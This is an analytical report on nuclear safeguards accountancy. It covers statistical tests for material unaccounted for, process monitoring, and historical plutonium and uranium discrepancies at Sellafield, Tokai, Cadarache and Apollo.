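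The simulated values for Page's test were independent and normally distributed, with a known standard deviation. Constant calibration errors break the assumption of independence, and they made Page's test so weak against a steady loss in the model plant of Avenhaus and colleagues. The figures in the table are therefore closer to an upper limit on how well the test would perform in a real plant.

### Eight kilograms at a plant of Rokkasho's size

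Losses remain hard to detect at the largest plants even with frequent balances. Frey, Bakel and colleagues (2011), in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, conclude that at plants such as Rokkasho in Japan, the probability of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium is low even with the most optimistic near-real-time methods in use. The probability is particularly low at the front end, where the figure for incoming plutonium comes from the shipper's reactor calculations, which have an uncertainty of 5% to 10%. In Cipiti's simulation, with errors that large, only removals made within a few hours were detectable.

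The simulated plant in the 2012 report processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. With a balance every 30 days, σMUF is about 8 kg. At a false alarm probability of 5%, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss within one period is 26%, compared with the IAEA's goal of 95%. By the 3.29 rule, the detection limit is 26 kg. This is much lower than the limit for an annual balance, but it applies only if the whole loss falls within the 30 days.

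### Process monitoring

Plants already record the level, density and temperature in their tanks every few seconds or minutes. Process monitoring uses these data to check whether the plant is operating as declared. For each step, software predicts a value and subtracts it from the measured one. Analysts then apply tests such as Page's to the series of these differences, called residuals.

A tank is either waiting or transferring. While it waits, its level should not change, so the prediction is the earlier reading. During a transfer, the volume that leaves one tank should equal the volume that arrives in the next. Losses while a tank waits are much easier to detect, because both readings come from the same gauge and its systematic error cancels.

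The 10,000-litre tank described earlier holds 2.5 grams of plutonium per litre. If each volume reading has a random error of 0.05%, or 5 litres, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 7 litres. If the plant fills the tank 300 times a year and the total false alarm probability is set at 5%, the detection limit for a single wait is about 37 litres, which contains 92 grams of plutonium. The detection limit of the same plant's material balance over a year was at least 83 kg.

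The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the gauge measures liquid and not plutonium. A diverter could replace solution with the same volume of another liquid of the right density. Burr and colleagues point out that at a plant handling about 50 kg of plutonium a day, concentrations downstream could return to normal before staff next measured them for the monthly balance. In Cipiti's simulations, volume balances detected direct removal but missed every substitution, which only a plutonium balance could detect.

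Inspectors can also monitor for the side effects of a particular method of diversion. Frey and colleagues considered an operator who leaves some fuel undissolved, so that plutonium goes out with the hulls, the pieces of metal cladding left after the fuel dissolves. In the 2012 report's version, the fuel normally spends 765 minutes in the acid and 99.9% of it dissolves. To divert 8 kg over 90 days, the operator needs to leave only another 0.17% undissolved, which is far too little for the material balance to detect. But this requires shortening every batch by about two hours, which timing the batches would reveal. The operator could instead lower the temperature or the acid concentration, but Frey and colleagues expect ordinary instruments to detect those changes too. They had not yet estimated the errors in their chemical model, and inspectors would need to verify that the operator had not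 tampered with the readings.

The gain applies only to the routes that someone has thought to monitor, and each extra monitor adds another chance of a false alarm. Burr and colleagues illustrate this with a flowmeter on one pipe in the simulated plant of 800 tonnes. They keep the total false alarm probability at 5% and assume that 8 kg leaves by a route the meter covers:

| Error of the flowmeter | Balance alone | Balance and flowmeter |
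|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 25% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 39% |
| 0.25% | 26% | 80% |

Adding the least accurate meter makes detection very slightly worse, because it halves the balance's false alarm allowance. With 20 independent tests instead of two, the best meter's own chance of detecting the loss would fall from 76% to about 45%. In 2012 the team had not yet built a full system that accounted for the number of tests, and they were still working out its false alarm rate.

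Burr and colleagues acknowledge that the material balance alone can be the best test when a diverter takes a little from many tanks over many periods. They claim a high detection probability only for specified routes and for abrupt losses. They agree with Lyman's objection that nobody can anticipate every route. For credible routes they have not specified, they claim only that an alarm is more likely than it would be without diversion.

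### Detectors that learn, and new kinds of plant

Machine-learning detectors need examples, and there are almost no examples of real diversion. Burr and colleagues suggest learning normal behaviour from plant data and simulating how each kind of diversion would change it. The detector's false alarm rate can then be estimated from real data, but its detection probability still depends on the simulation. Some detectors, such as the gamma monitor at H-Canyon, need no diversion examples because they learn only what is normal. Cipiti and colleagues tried a simple version that learned the slope of the cumulative balance and responded when the slope changed. In the 300-hour removal, it raised the alarm at about the same time as Page's test.

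New types of plant lack even data from normal operation. Burr and colleagues simulated a plant that separates used fuel with electric current in molten salt. They had so little operating experience to draw on that they assumed random errors of 1% and systematic errors of 0.5% purely for illustration. With those values, the daily balance had a standard deviation about 17 times that of the residual for incoming material, mostly because so much material was inside the plant. A loss at the input would stand out in that residual long before it showed in the balance.

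A molten-salt reactor with liquid fuel would pose a similar difficulty, because the reactor itself is a bulk-handling facility. It also produces and consumes plutonium, so its book inventory depends partly on a calculation of the nuclear reactions. If the salt held 500 kg of plutonium and the difference between the calculated and measured amounts had a standard deviation of 1%, the detection limit would be about 16 kg.

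A pebble-bed reactor is closer to an item facility, since its fuel comes in solid spheres that a machine can count. If each sphere held 7 grams of uranium enriched to 15%, a diverter would need about 71,000 of them to collect 75 kg of uranium-235. A reliable count would reveal a loss that large, but the amount of plutonium in used spheres would again be partly calculated.

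## What published plant records show

The IAEA has to keep states' accounting reports confidential, so most MUF figures from working plants never become public. The United States and Britain have published some of theirs, covering decades of operation. Nobody knows how much material, if any, was actually missing from these plants, unlike in a trial, where the staff know how much they removed.

### The American totals

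*The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012) gives a single balance for all the plutonium the government had produced or acquired since 1944, most of it for weapons.

| Entry | Plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.7 |
| Used in war and weapons tests | −3.4 |
| Decay, fission and transmutation | −1.8 |
| Discarded as waste | −7.8 |
| Sent abroad or to industry | −1.0 |
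| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Inventory difference | −2.4 |
| Inventory in September 2009 | 95.4 |

The inventory difference is an apparent loss of 2.4 tonnes, or 2.1% of the plutonium acquired. That is 300 significant quantities.

An earlier version of the balance, which ran to 1994, had a difference of 2.8 tonnes. It shrank because workers found some of the unaccounted-for plutonium still on site, recovering 0.3 tonnes while clearing out the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado and 0.1 tonnes at the Hanford site in Washington State.

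The U.S. Department of Energy thinks understated plutonium in waste explains much of the rest. From 1954 to 1970, Rocky Flats sent waste to Idaho for burial, but staff could not accurately measure the plutonium in the containers. The original records put the total plutonium at 333 kg, but a 1995 study by the two sites raised it to 1,101 kg. For 1960 alone, the figure rose from 4.4 to 70 kg. If accountants entered the extra plutonium in the national balance, the inventory difference would fall to about 1.6 tonnes.

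This explanation is plausible, but it depends on waste estimates that the department describes as very uncertain. The department estimates that the waste contains 9.7 tonnes of plutonium, 1.9 tonnes more than the balance lists as discarded. That would account for most of the apparent loss of 2.4 tonnes. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tonnes, which would turn the loss into an apparent gain of 2.5 tonnes. A theft of 50 kg would make no visible difference to either result.

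For highly enriched uranium, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* gives a total difference of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 between 1945 and September 1996, split about evenly between government and commercial sites. That is more than 120 significant quantities, but only about 0.4% of the 859 tonnes produced (a production figure that the History News Network quotes from the same study). The total leaves out the enrichment cascades at the gaseous diffusion plants because staff had no practical way to separate the small, highly enriched part of the cascades' inventory from the rest.

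The site figures vary much more than the total suggests. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee had an apparent loss of 1,017 kg, while Savannah River in South Carolina had an apparent gain of 422 kg. Savannah River can't have gained uranium-235 from nothing, so its accounts must have been wrong by at least that much. Errors of that size at other sites could produce large apparent losses or hide real ones.

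At the commercial sites, the differences came to 995 kg before 1968 and 549 kg in the 28 years after. The U.S. Department of Energy attributes much of the historical total to poorer instruments and less rigorous accounting before the mid-1970s. It also lists causes that don't average out over time, such as biased measurements, unmeasured waste and hold-up. The largest commercial difference, 345 kg, was at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, whose losses investigators examined for years.

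In its *Report on Strategic Special Nuclear Material Inventory Differences* for April to September 1977, the Department of Energy concluded that nobody had stolen or diverted a significant amount of material. It based this partly on the inventory data and the explanations for them, and partly on the absence of physical signs of an attempted theft.

### Sellafield year by year

A total for 50 or 65 years gives little information about how much MUF varies from one balance to the next. British figures are more useful for this. According to Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament, the government had published them annually since 1977, with figures going back to 1970–71.

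The best-known figure came out in February 2005, when an audit of the Sellafield site reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg, more than three significant quantities. Lyman reports that BNFL, which ran the site, insisted the figure did not mean anyone had removed material. In a statement quoted by the trade news site edie, BNFL compared its figures to those of the gold industry, where the amount recovered never exactly matches the estimate for the ore.

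Sellafield has since reported larger differences. The table gives its plutonium figures for eight of the years since 2012, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's annual *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites*. The British sign convention is the reverse of the usual one for MUF, so a minus means an apparent loss.

| Year | Plutonium at Sellafield (kg) |
|---|---|
| 2012/13 | −5.5 |
| 2016/17 | −38.2 |
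| 2018/19 | −38.5 |
| 2019/20 | −2.1 |
| 2020/21 | +16.8 |
| 2021/22 | −2.9 |
| 2022/23 | −25.2 |
| 2023/24 | +9.0 |

The site has had differences of tens of kilograms before. Hansard (1982) gives plutonium figures of 24.1 kg for 1977–78 and 20.2 kg for 1978–79.

The last six rows are consecutive years, so they can serve as a rough test. They add up to an apparent loss of 42.9 kg, or about 7 kg a year. The annual figures have a standard deviation of 21 kg, which gives the average a standard error of about 8.5 kg. The average is therefore consistent both with no loss and with the loss of one significant quantity every year, or 48 kg in total. The choice of years also matters, because without 2018/19 the total apparent loss is only 4.4 kg.

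None of this suggests that anyone took plutonium from Sellafield. Britain already has nuclear weapons and a military stock of plutonium, so its government would have little reason to divert any. But the same figures from a country without nuclear weapons would be just as hard to interpret.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation stated that the figures for 2016/17, when the apparent loss was 38.2 kg, showed "no evidence of a leak, diversion or theft". This is true but only weakly reassuring, because a theft of 8 kg would probably not have produced any evidence in these figures. With a standard deviation of 21 kg and a 5% false alarm probability, a loss of that size has about a 10% chance of raising an alarm in a given year. The regulator is more careful in its general guidance, *Nuclear materials balance*, which calls inventory differences one of several indicators and lists other protections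 against theft, such as restricted access and radiation monitors at exits.

Records from closed plants can be easier to explain because workers eventually take the equipment apart. At Dounreay in Scotland, they found 2.29 kg of highly enriched uranium while dismantling an old fuel fabrication plant. Nuclear Engineering International reports that some of it had been in ventilation ducts and process equipment.

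The figures for 2024/25 include an apparent loss of 5.6 tonnes of uranium, none of it highly enriched, at the Capenhurst enrichment site. According to a note, investigators have accounted for all the material apparently lost at the site's chemical plant.

### Do real MUF values follow the normal distribution?

The alarm thresholds in earlier sections assume that MUF is normally distributed around zero when nothing is missing. *Analysis of Some Available Data on Material Unaccounted For (MUF)* (Singh, 1971), from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in West Germany, was an early test of this assumption on real data. It collected 241 published MUF values and expressed each as a percentage of the plant's input.

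Singh measured how lopsided the values were (their skewness) and how many of them lay far from the average (their kurtosis). He divided each measure by its standard deviation and counted a set of values as roughly normal if both results were below 2. Four sets passed:

| Source of values | Number | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reprocessing plant | 30 | +0.18% | 1.25% |
| One plant of unknown type | 26 | +0.22% | 0.70% |
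| Uranium-235 plants | 25 | +0.23% | 0.22% |
| Plutonium plants other than reprocessing | 19 | +0.14% | 0.67% |

When Singh pooled these 100 values, their distribution was no longer normal. It was nearly symmetrical but had too many extreme values, with a kurtosis of 6.5. One would expect this from mixing plants with very different measurement errors, even if each plant's values are normally distributed. An inspectorate that set one alarm threshold for all plants would get too many alarms from plants with imprecise measurements and too few from plants with precise ones.

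But passing the test is fairly weak evidence of normality. Singh notes that the test needs at least 50 values, and none of the four sets had more than 30. Two of the sets passed only narrowly, with results of 1.9.

The assumption that the values centre on zero fit the records less well. About 80% of the 241 values were positive, meaning apparent losses. The average was +0.38% of input, about six times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The average for the reprocessing plant's 30 balances was smaller than its standard error, so those balances alone could not have established a bias.

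For the uranium-235 plants, the bias was as large as the standard deviation. An alarm set at 1.645 standard deviations above zero would have gone off for 6 of the 25 values, or 24% of the time instead of 5%.

Singh doubted that measurement bias was the cause, because the methods in many plants would all have to be wrong in the same direction. He thought it more likely that material was leaving in unmeasured waste or building up inside the plants. The average also stayed fairly stable as a percentage of input, which suggested to him that these losses grew with the amount processed. That fits what the Americans later found at Rocky Flats. But theft in proportion to throughput would produce the same pattern, and Singh's data can't separate the two.

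He also tested whether known measurement errors could explain the spread. He divided each of 89 MUF values from known types of plant by the systematic error expected for that type. If the expected errors were right and nothing else contributed, about 5% of the results should have been more than 1.96 from zero in either direction, but 19 of them (21%) were. With a one-sided alarm at 1.645, 20% of the results would have exceeded the threshold instead of the expected 5%.

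Some of that excess may come from Singh's error estimates, since he applied figures for reprocessing plants to other plants. The values are also more than 50 years old, and measurement has improved since. Still, they come from real balances, and a σMUF calculated from measurement error alone was clearly too small for them.

### When a figure leads to an investigation

Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh (1972), in *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)*, proposed a rule that allows for ordinary process losses. Inspectors would first compare a MUF with a threshold based on measurement error. If the MUF was higher, they would compare it with a second threshold based on the average and spread of past MUFs, which include those losses. They would look for further explanations only if the MUF exceeded both thresholds.

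The rule would prevent many false alarms, but if a steady theft had already begun, the rule would treat it as normal, as would the learning period in Sandia's simulated plant.

American regulation also uses past differences. The NRC's rules are in Part 74 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. As they stood in 2025, the strictest ones applied to private plants with at least 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These plants had to take a physical inventory every six months and calculate the inventory difference and its standard error, which corresponds to σMUF. Two results required an investigation and a report to the NRC:

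- a standard error of 0.1% or more of the active inventory, which is roughly the sum of the opening inventory, receipts, removals and closing inventory
- an inventory difference of more than three standard errors that was also above a fixed minimum, which was 200 grams for plutonium and 300 grams for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

After a large difference, the plant had to compare it with its earlier ones, and the NRC could order a new inventory.

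The invented fuel plant from the first section had an active inventory of about 1,038 kg for the year, so its standard error would have to stay below 1.04 kg. It was 1.27 kg, so the plant would have had to investigate its measurements. The MUF of 1.2 kg was far below the alarm threshold of 3.8 kg and would not have led to an investigation by itself. The limit on the standard error also makes it harder for an operator to hide a loss by exaggerating measurement errors.

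The U.S. Department of Energy says that staff at the government's own sites review security records alongside the inventory difference. If they find no sign of a break-in or of theft by an employee, they consider theft less likely. They can also shut down an operation until they have resolved the difference.

In 2004, a British member of Parliament asked what weight limits the government considered acceptable for MUF. The minister referred him to the IAEA's standards for measurement uncertainty (Hansard, 2004). Those standards are percentages, so the acceptable weight increases with the amount of material a plant handles.

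At a plant the size of Rokkasho in Japan, a large loss could go undetected even under the American limit. At full capacity, the plant would process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. Active inventory counts plutonium both entering and leaving, so over six months it would be at least 8 tonnes. A standard error just under the limit would be about 8 kg, and the alarm threshold 24 kg, or three significant quantities. In August 2024, the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, postponed the plant's completion again, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

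## What investigations of large discrepancies found

When a MUF is too large for measurement error to explain, investigators have to look for the material. They have done so at plants in Japan, Britain, France and the United States, and usually found an ordinary cause, such as dust in the equipment or a broken pipe, often after years of searching. In one American case, people still disagree about whether someone stole the uranium.

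### Dust in the gloveboxes

Hold-up is the material that remains inside the equipment after staff run the process down for an inventory. In plants that handle plutonium powder, the powder sticks to surfaces and collects in cracks, corners and pores. The amount of hold-up can keep growing for as long as the plant runs.

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, north of Tokyo, started making mixed uranium-plutonium fuel in 1988. Its designers expected about 1.5 kg of hold-up in each of its 17 gloveboxes, or 25 kg in all, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) puts the plant's MUF in 1994 at about 69 kg. Most of the hold-up was in three gloveboxes, which contained about 43 kg, nearly ten times what the designers had expected there.

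If the 69 kg built up evenly over six years, it added 11.5 kg to the MUF each year. A diverter taking almost one and a half significant quantities a year would have produced the same series of balances.

Measurement error could not plausibly explain a gap that large, so the plutonium was either still in the building or had left it. With the 0.5% measurement uncertainty the IAEA expects of plutonium fuel plants, σMUF would reach 69 kg only if the plant had processed 13,800 kg of plutonium, twice as much as the Tokai reprocessing plant extracted in its first 25 years.

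The plant's operator, the government-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), had noticed the problem soon after the plant opened and had worked with Los Alamos on an instrument that measured hold-up without opening the gloveboxes. The measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%.

Suppose the instrument found exactly 69 kg, so that the hold-up seemed to account for the whole MUF. If 15% is one standard deviation, or 10.4 kg, the instrument would read at least 8 kg too high 22% of the time, so there could easily have been 61 kg in the gloveboxes and 8 kg somewhere else. Ruling out a loss of 8 kg with 95% confidence would require a standard deviation of at most 4.9 kg (8/1.645), about 7% of the hold-up. Lyman attributes part of the 15% to measurement biases, which repeated measurements would not have reduced.

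The IAEA therefore wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, take out the plutonium and analyse it chemically. PNC refused, and the dispute continued until May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, made the discrepancy public. A PNC spokesman said the company had never expected so much plutonium to stick in the production line (Nuclear Monitor, *PU no longer unaccounted for?*, 1994).

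PNC then shut the plant, recovered the hold-up and replaced old gloveboxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the plutonium had been in the plant, but Kuperman and colleagues point out that the remainder was still not below one significant quantity. The announcement came more than two years after the disclosure, whereas the IAEA's goal is to detect the loss of such material within a month.

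Tokai had a related problem with scrap from decades of fuel research. In the mid-1990s, the press reported that the scrap contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. This plutonium was in the accounts, but much of it was too impure to measure well. For heavily contaminated scrap, the error was 10% to 50%, against the 4% the IAEA expects. Even at 10%, the error on 150 kg is 15 kg, which gives a detection limit of 49 kg, or six significant quantities. The IAEA again wanted chemical treatment, and in 1998 it announced that PNC would spend five years making the scrap uniform enough to sample and analyse.

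### A gap between calculation and measurement

The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy, which came from differences between the shipper's figures and the plant's own. The shipper's figure for used fuel is a reactor calculation, and the plant measures the material only after dissolving the fuel.

On 28 January 2003, Japan's science ministry reported that these differences had totaled 206 kg since the plant opened in 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reports that the ministry denied any illicit removal. The plant had extracted 6,890 kg in that time, according to the newspaper Dawn, so the shortfall was 2.9% of the plutonium that should have been in the fuel.

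Whether a shortfall of 206 kg is large depends on the assumed error. If the error is 1%, the IAEA's figure for a reprocessing plant, one standard deviation is 71 kg and the shortfall is almost three standard deviations. But reactor calculations can have an uncertainty of 5% to 10%. If those errors were all in the same direction, even 5% would amount to 355 kg, and a shortfall of 206 kg would be unremarkable.

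About two months later the ministry published a breakdown, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports:

| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Mixed with high-level liquid waste | 106 |
| Radioactive decay in storage | 29 |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 |
| Still unaccounted for | 59 |
| Total | 206 |

The ministry said the IAEA had endorsed its findings. Kuperman and colleagues are more sceptical, because it is unclear how anyone could derive such precise figures from hard-to-measure waste and fuel tubes. Their doubt seems justified. If the waste measurements had a systematic error of 7%, the IAEA's target for dilute waste solutions, the figure of 106 kg alone would be uncertain by more than 7 kg.

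The remaining 59 kg is less than one standard deviation at the 1% level, so it needs no special explanation, but it is more than seven significant quantities. The ministry narrowed the gap mainly by recalculating, unlike PNC at the fuel plant. A search would have been difficult because some of the waste was already in solid glass.

In a similar American case in 1969, a reprocessing plant had a MUF of more than 40 kg of plutonium. Workers there did search, flushing and inspecting all the vessels, sumps and catch basins, but they recovered less than a tenth of the missing amount. Charles Ferguson describes the case in a chapter of Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014).

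Much of the plutonium had probably never existed. The plant's input figures came from reactor calculations, which several independent analyses had found tended to overstate production. After a more accurate measurement system replaced these calculations in the early 1970s, MUF fell by almost a factor of ten. The search showed that most of the 40 kg was not in the equipment, but it could not show whether that discrepancy came from error or theft.

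### The leak at Thorp

The leak at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (Thorp) at Sellafield is the closest thing to a natural experiment on prolonged loss. Dissolved fuel escaped from a pipe for at least eight months while the plant kept running and its accountants kept comparing inputs with measurements. Investigators could then measure how much had escaped.

The pipe led to one of two accountancy tanks, where staff measure the dissolved fuel for the first time. The tanks hang from the ceiling so that staff can weigh them, and pulses of air stir the contents before sampling. Late in the design, engineers removed the blocks that limited the tanks' sideways movement, because they feared the blocks would strain the walls in an earthquake. They considered this safe as long as operators stirred only full tanks, for three hours at a time.

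According to Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, from 1996 operators stirred the tanks for longer, and sometimes when they were only partly full, to see whether this would make the plutonium and uranium measurements more accurate. This made the tanks swing further, and the pipe eventually broke from metal fatigue, causing a real loss of material.

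The official investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, summarised in Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, found that the leak began before 28 August 2004. By the time it was discovered on 20 April 2005, about 83 cubic metres of liquid had escaped, containing some 22 tonnes of fuel and around 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues give a higher figure of 190 kg of plutonium.

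The liquid escaped before reaching the tank, so it never entered Thorp's measured accounts. It appeared only in the shipper/receiver difference, which staff calculated for each campaign (a batch of work for one customer). The normal range for this difference was ±0.45%. The table shows other signs of a leak that staff had. Its dates come from the official investigation and from the company's own inquiry, which Nuclear Engineering International described.

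| Date | Sign of a leak | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Difference of 0.59% for the first campaign | Staff did not consider it significant |
| 28 August 2004 | 50 grams of uranium per litre in a sump | Decision-makers did not see the result |
| 26 November 2004 | 9 grams per litre in a second sump | None |
| 15 January 2005 | Liquid in the sump rose 8 cm, and the cell warmed by 3°C | None |
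| 24 February 2005 | 60 grams per litre in the second sump | None |
| 17 March 2005 | Difference of 3% for the second campaign | Staff suspected a calculation error |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final differences of 3.9% and 9% | Managers requested a camera inspection |
| 20 April 2005 | Camera showed the liquid on the cell floor | The plant had shut down the day before |

If the normal range covers 95% of results, the standard deviation is 0.23%. The first difference, 0.59%, was therefore 2.6 standard deviations from zero, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about one campaign in 100. The 3% result was 13 standard deviations from zero, and no reasonable estimate of measurement error could explain it.

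The accounts were slow partly because the plant organised them by campaign. The second campaign ran from 9 September to 29 January, and its result came 47 days later. A litre that leaked on the first day could not affect a completed campaign figure for 189 days. Livens and Bodel explain in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the calculations can take more than a month and were not intended for monitoring the plant.

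Even so, staff did not discover the leak until 34 days after the 3% result. An independent check had confirmed the figure, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that everyone from operators to managers still thought a loss of this size had to be a paperwork error. They believed that a modern plant with welded pipes would not leak, although another part of Thorp had leaked for years before anyone noticed in 1998.

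The instruments meant to detect leaks had also failed. The level gauge in the sump had been in a low-level alarm 85% of the time since 2000, according to Livens and Bodel, and staff had learned to ignore it. The gauge stuck when the liquid rose. Staff obtained only one successful sample from the sump between November 2003 and April 2005, and it contained uranium.

Process monitoring could have helped, because the plant's computers recorded the volume that left one tank and the volume that arrived in the accountancy tank, and the difference was growing. Burrows and colleagues say that operators did not routinely look at these records, and that the difference would have been noticeable only after the leak became large.

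In 2001, BNFL and Euratom, the European inspectorate, described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as fully operational. After the leak, BNFL said that its accountancy system was not designed to track material in anything like real time. Lyman concludes that the earlier claim was a bluff, and he finds no sign that Euratom's inspectors noticed the loss before the operator did. A more charitable possibility is that the frequent balances covered only the stages after the accountancy tank and so could not have included the leak.

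Once staff accepted that the loss was real, they used the accounts to estimate it accurately. On 18 April, two days before the camera found the liquid, they calculated that about 85 cubic metres had escaped. The inspection found 83. Workers pumped the liquid back into tanks. The company later pleaded guilty to breaching its site licence and paid a £500,000 fine.

The leak was much easier to detect than a competent diversion would have been. Nobody was hiding it or limiting its size, and most of the warning signs came from liquid collecting in the building, which a thief would have taken away. If the pipe had leaked 8 kg of plutonium instead of 160 kg, the 3% and 9% discrepancies would have been about 0.15% and 0.45%, both within the normal range.

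### Old records and gloveboxes at Cadarache

At Cadarache in southern France, the company Cogema made mixed uranium-plutonium fuel under Euratom safeguards. In 2002, Euratom reported that the annual inventory had found an "unacceptable amount" of plutonium unaccounted for. The eventual explanation, which Euratom had accepted by September 2004, was that inspectors and operators used different measurement methods and that old accounting records defined some materials poorly. Lyman finds it odd that old records should cause a problem only in 2002. This is a fair point, though a new measurement of long-stored material could explain the timing.

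The plant later had a discrepancy in the opposite direction. When it closed in 2004, its operator estimated that the gloveboxes held about 8 kg of plutonium. In October 2009, France's Atomic Energy Commission announced that workers had already collected 22 kg and that the total might reach 39 kg. The French nuclear safety authority ordered a halt to the dismantling.

Finding extra plutonium also exposes a weakness in the accounts. If the gloveboxes contained 39 kg, someone could have removed 31 kg, or nearly four significant quantities, and the remainder would have matched the estimate.

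### Uranium from Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed highly enriched uranium for the American government at Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965, the plant could not account for about 100 kg of uranium, and over the next few years it could not account for roughly another 100 kg. Some people think the uranium went into waste, pipes and floors, as it did at other plants. Others think that NUMEC's owners or people close to them passed it to Israel for its nuclear weapons.

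Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argues for theft in another chapter of Sokolski's book. He quotes these government figures for the uranium-235 unaccounted for at Apollo:

| Period | Unaccounted for | Share of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 1968 | 269 kg | more than 2% |
| 1969 to 1978 | 76 kg | less than 0.2% |

The early losses were far beyond ordinary measurement error. The IAEA expects uranium fuel plants to have a σMUF of 0.3%, so a loss of 2% is more than six σMUF. A 2% loss was also high by the standards of the time. The 25 balances from uranium-235 plants that Singh collected in 1971 had an average MUF of only 0.23%, even with ordinary process losses included.

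Gilinsky stresses that losses were unusually high while NUMEC's original managers ran the plant and fell sharply afterwards, even though throughput increased. That is consistent with theft, but also with more careful operators taking over. Ferguson thinks better accounting systems probably helped reduce MUF at American commercial plants generally after 1968.

The dismantling of the plant, which began in 1978, did not settle the matter. Workers recovered 95 kg of uranium-235 from equipment and structures, and they estimated that another 31 kg remained in the concrete floor and walls. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in *The Samson Option* that this was the missing 100 kg. Gilinsky replies that the plant's total MUF from 1957 to 1978 was 463 kg, so even after subtracting all 126 kg, 337 kg is still missing. (That is close to the 345 kg in the table, which may already allow for the recovered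 material.)

This reply shows that the recovered uranium can't account for the whole loss, but it doesn't show that anyone stole the rest. The find also partly supports the other side, because it proves that a large amount of uranium could collect in the building.

The accounts can't establish which of the two explanations is correct. One reason is that uranium found in a concrete floor could have been spilled in 1958 or 1975, so finding it does not show what happened to the material missing in 1965. Another reason is that the MUF was only what remained after the plant had subtracted its estimates of known losses, such as escaping gases and liquids. Gilinsky suspects that both NUMEC and its regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, made those estimates generous to keep the announced losses small. Some of the recovered uranium may therefore already have been counted as a known loss, and subtracting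 it from the MUF would count it twice.

The rest of the evidence comes from outside the accounts. The Central Intelligence Agency came to believe that the uranium had gone to Israel, and circumstantial evidence connected NUMEC's owners with Israel. According to Gilinsky, neither the Atomic Energy Commission nor the Federal Bureau of Investigation ever investigated the loss comprehensively, and the key documents are still secret. He considers the theft proven beyond reasonable doubt. Sokolski's introduction also treats it as a fact, but Ferguson, in the same book, calls it alleged. The intelligence and the unusual loss rate make theft a serious possibility, but it is hard to be as confident as Gilinsky without seeing the documents.

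### Why investigators had to search

In these cases, more statistical tests on the same figures would not have distinguished plutonium dust in a glovebox from stolen plutonium. People settled the question at Tokai's fuel plant by opening the gloveboxes, and at Thorp by sending in a camera. Doubts remained about the waste from Tokai's reprocessing plant, which was impractical to search, and about Apollo, where the search came more than a decade too late.

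PNC refused the access needed for a search until the dispute became public, even though Japan generally cooperated with the IAEA. Kuperman and colleagues quote the designers of the safeguards at Rokkasho, who called "open and full cooperation" between the agency, the state and the operator the most important factor in the safeguards' success. Investigators can't count on such cooperation in a country whose intentions are in doubt.

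In 2022, the IAEA found a discrepancy in the amount of natural uranium at an Iranian conversion plant, which turns uranium into the chemical forms needed for enrichment or fuel. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so it takes more than 10 tonnes to provide one significant quantity, which is 75 kg of uranium-235. A much smaller discrepancy can still matter if it suggests that a state has used uranium without declaring it.

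### The gaps nobody investigated

Apart from Apollo, none of these cases produced good evidence of theft. But that doesn't show that theft is rare, because investigators looked only at gaps large enough to notice. The extra plutonium at Cadarache, about 31 kg, was the smallest of these discrepancies whose size is known, and it was nearly four significant quantities. Someone who wanted material for a single bomb would have left a much smaller gap, and an operator who falsified the inventory might have left none.

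The sample is probably biased in another way too. Several of these cases are well known because critics of safeguards collected them as examples of failure. A discrepancy that staff explain within a week is unlikely to appear in a newspaper or a book, so investigations in general may be quicker than these were.

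## Does a detection limit above one bomb's worth make safeguards ineffective?

Critics cite Tokai, Thorp and Cadarache as evidence that the IAEA can't safeguard large plutonium plants. Marvin Miller had made the argument before most of those cases came to light. In his 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, he calculated a detection limit of 246 kg. Since then, the dispute has been more about the implications of that calculation than about the arithmetic.

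### Miller's standard

According to Lyman, Miller thought it reasonable to treat the IAEA's detection goals as performance criteria. The goals, set by an advisory group of outside experts in the 1970s, are a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity and a false alarm probability of about 5%. Miller wanted to hold the IAEA to them partly to keep the international system credible. He also thought a strict standard would push states to keep accounts good enough to deter thieves inside their own plants.

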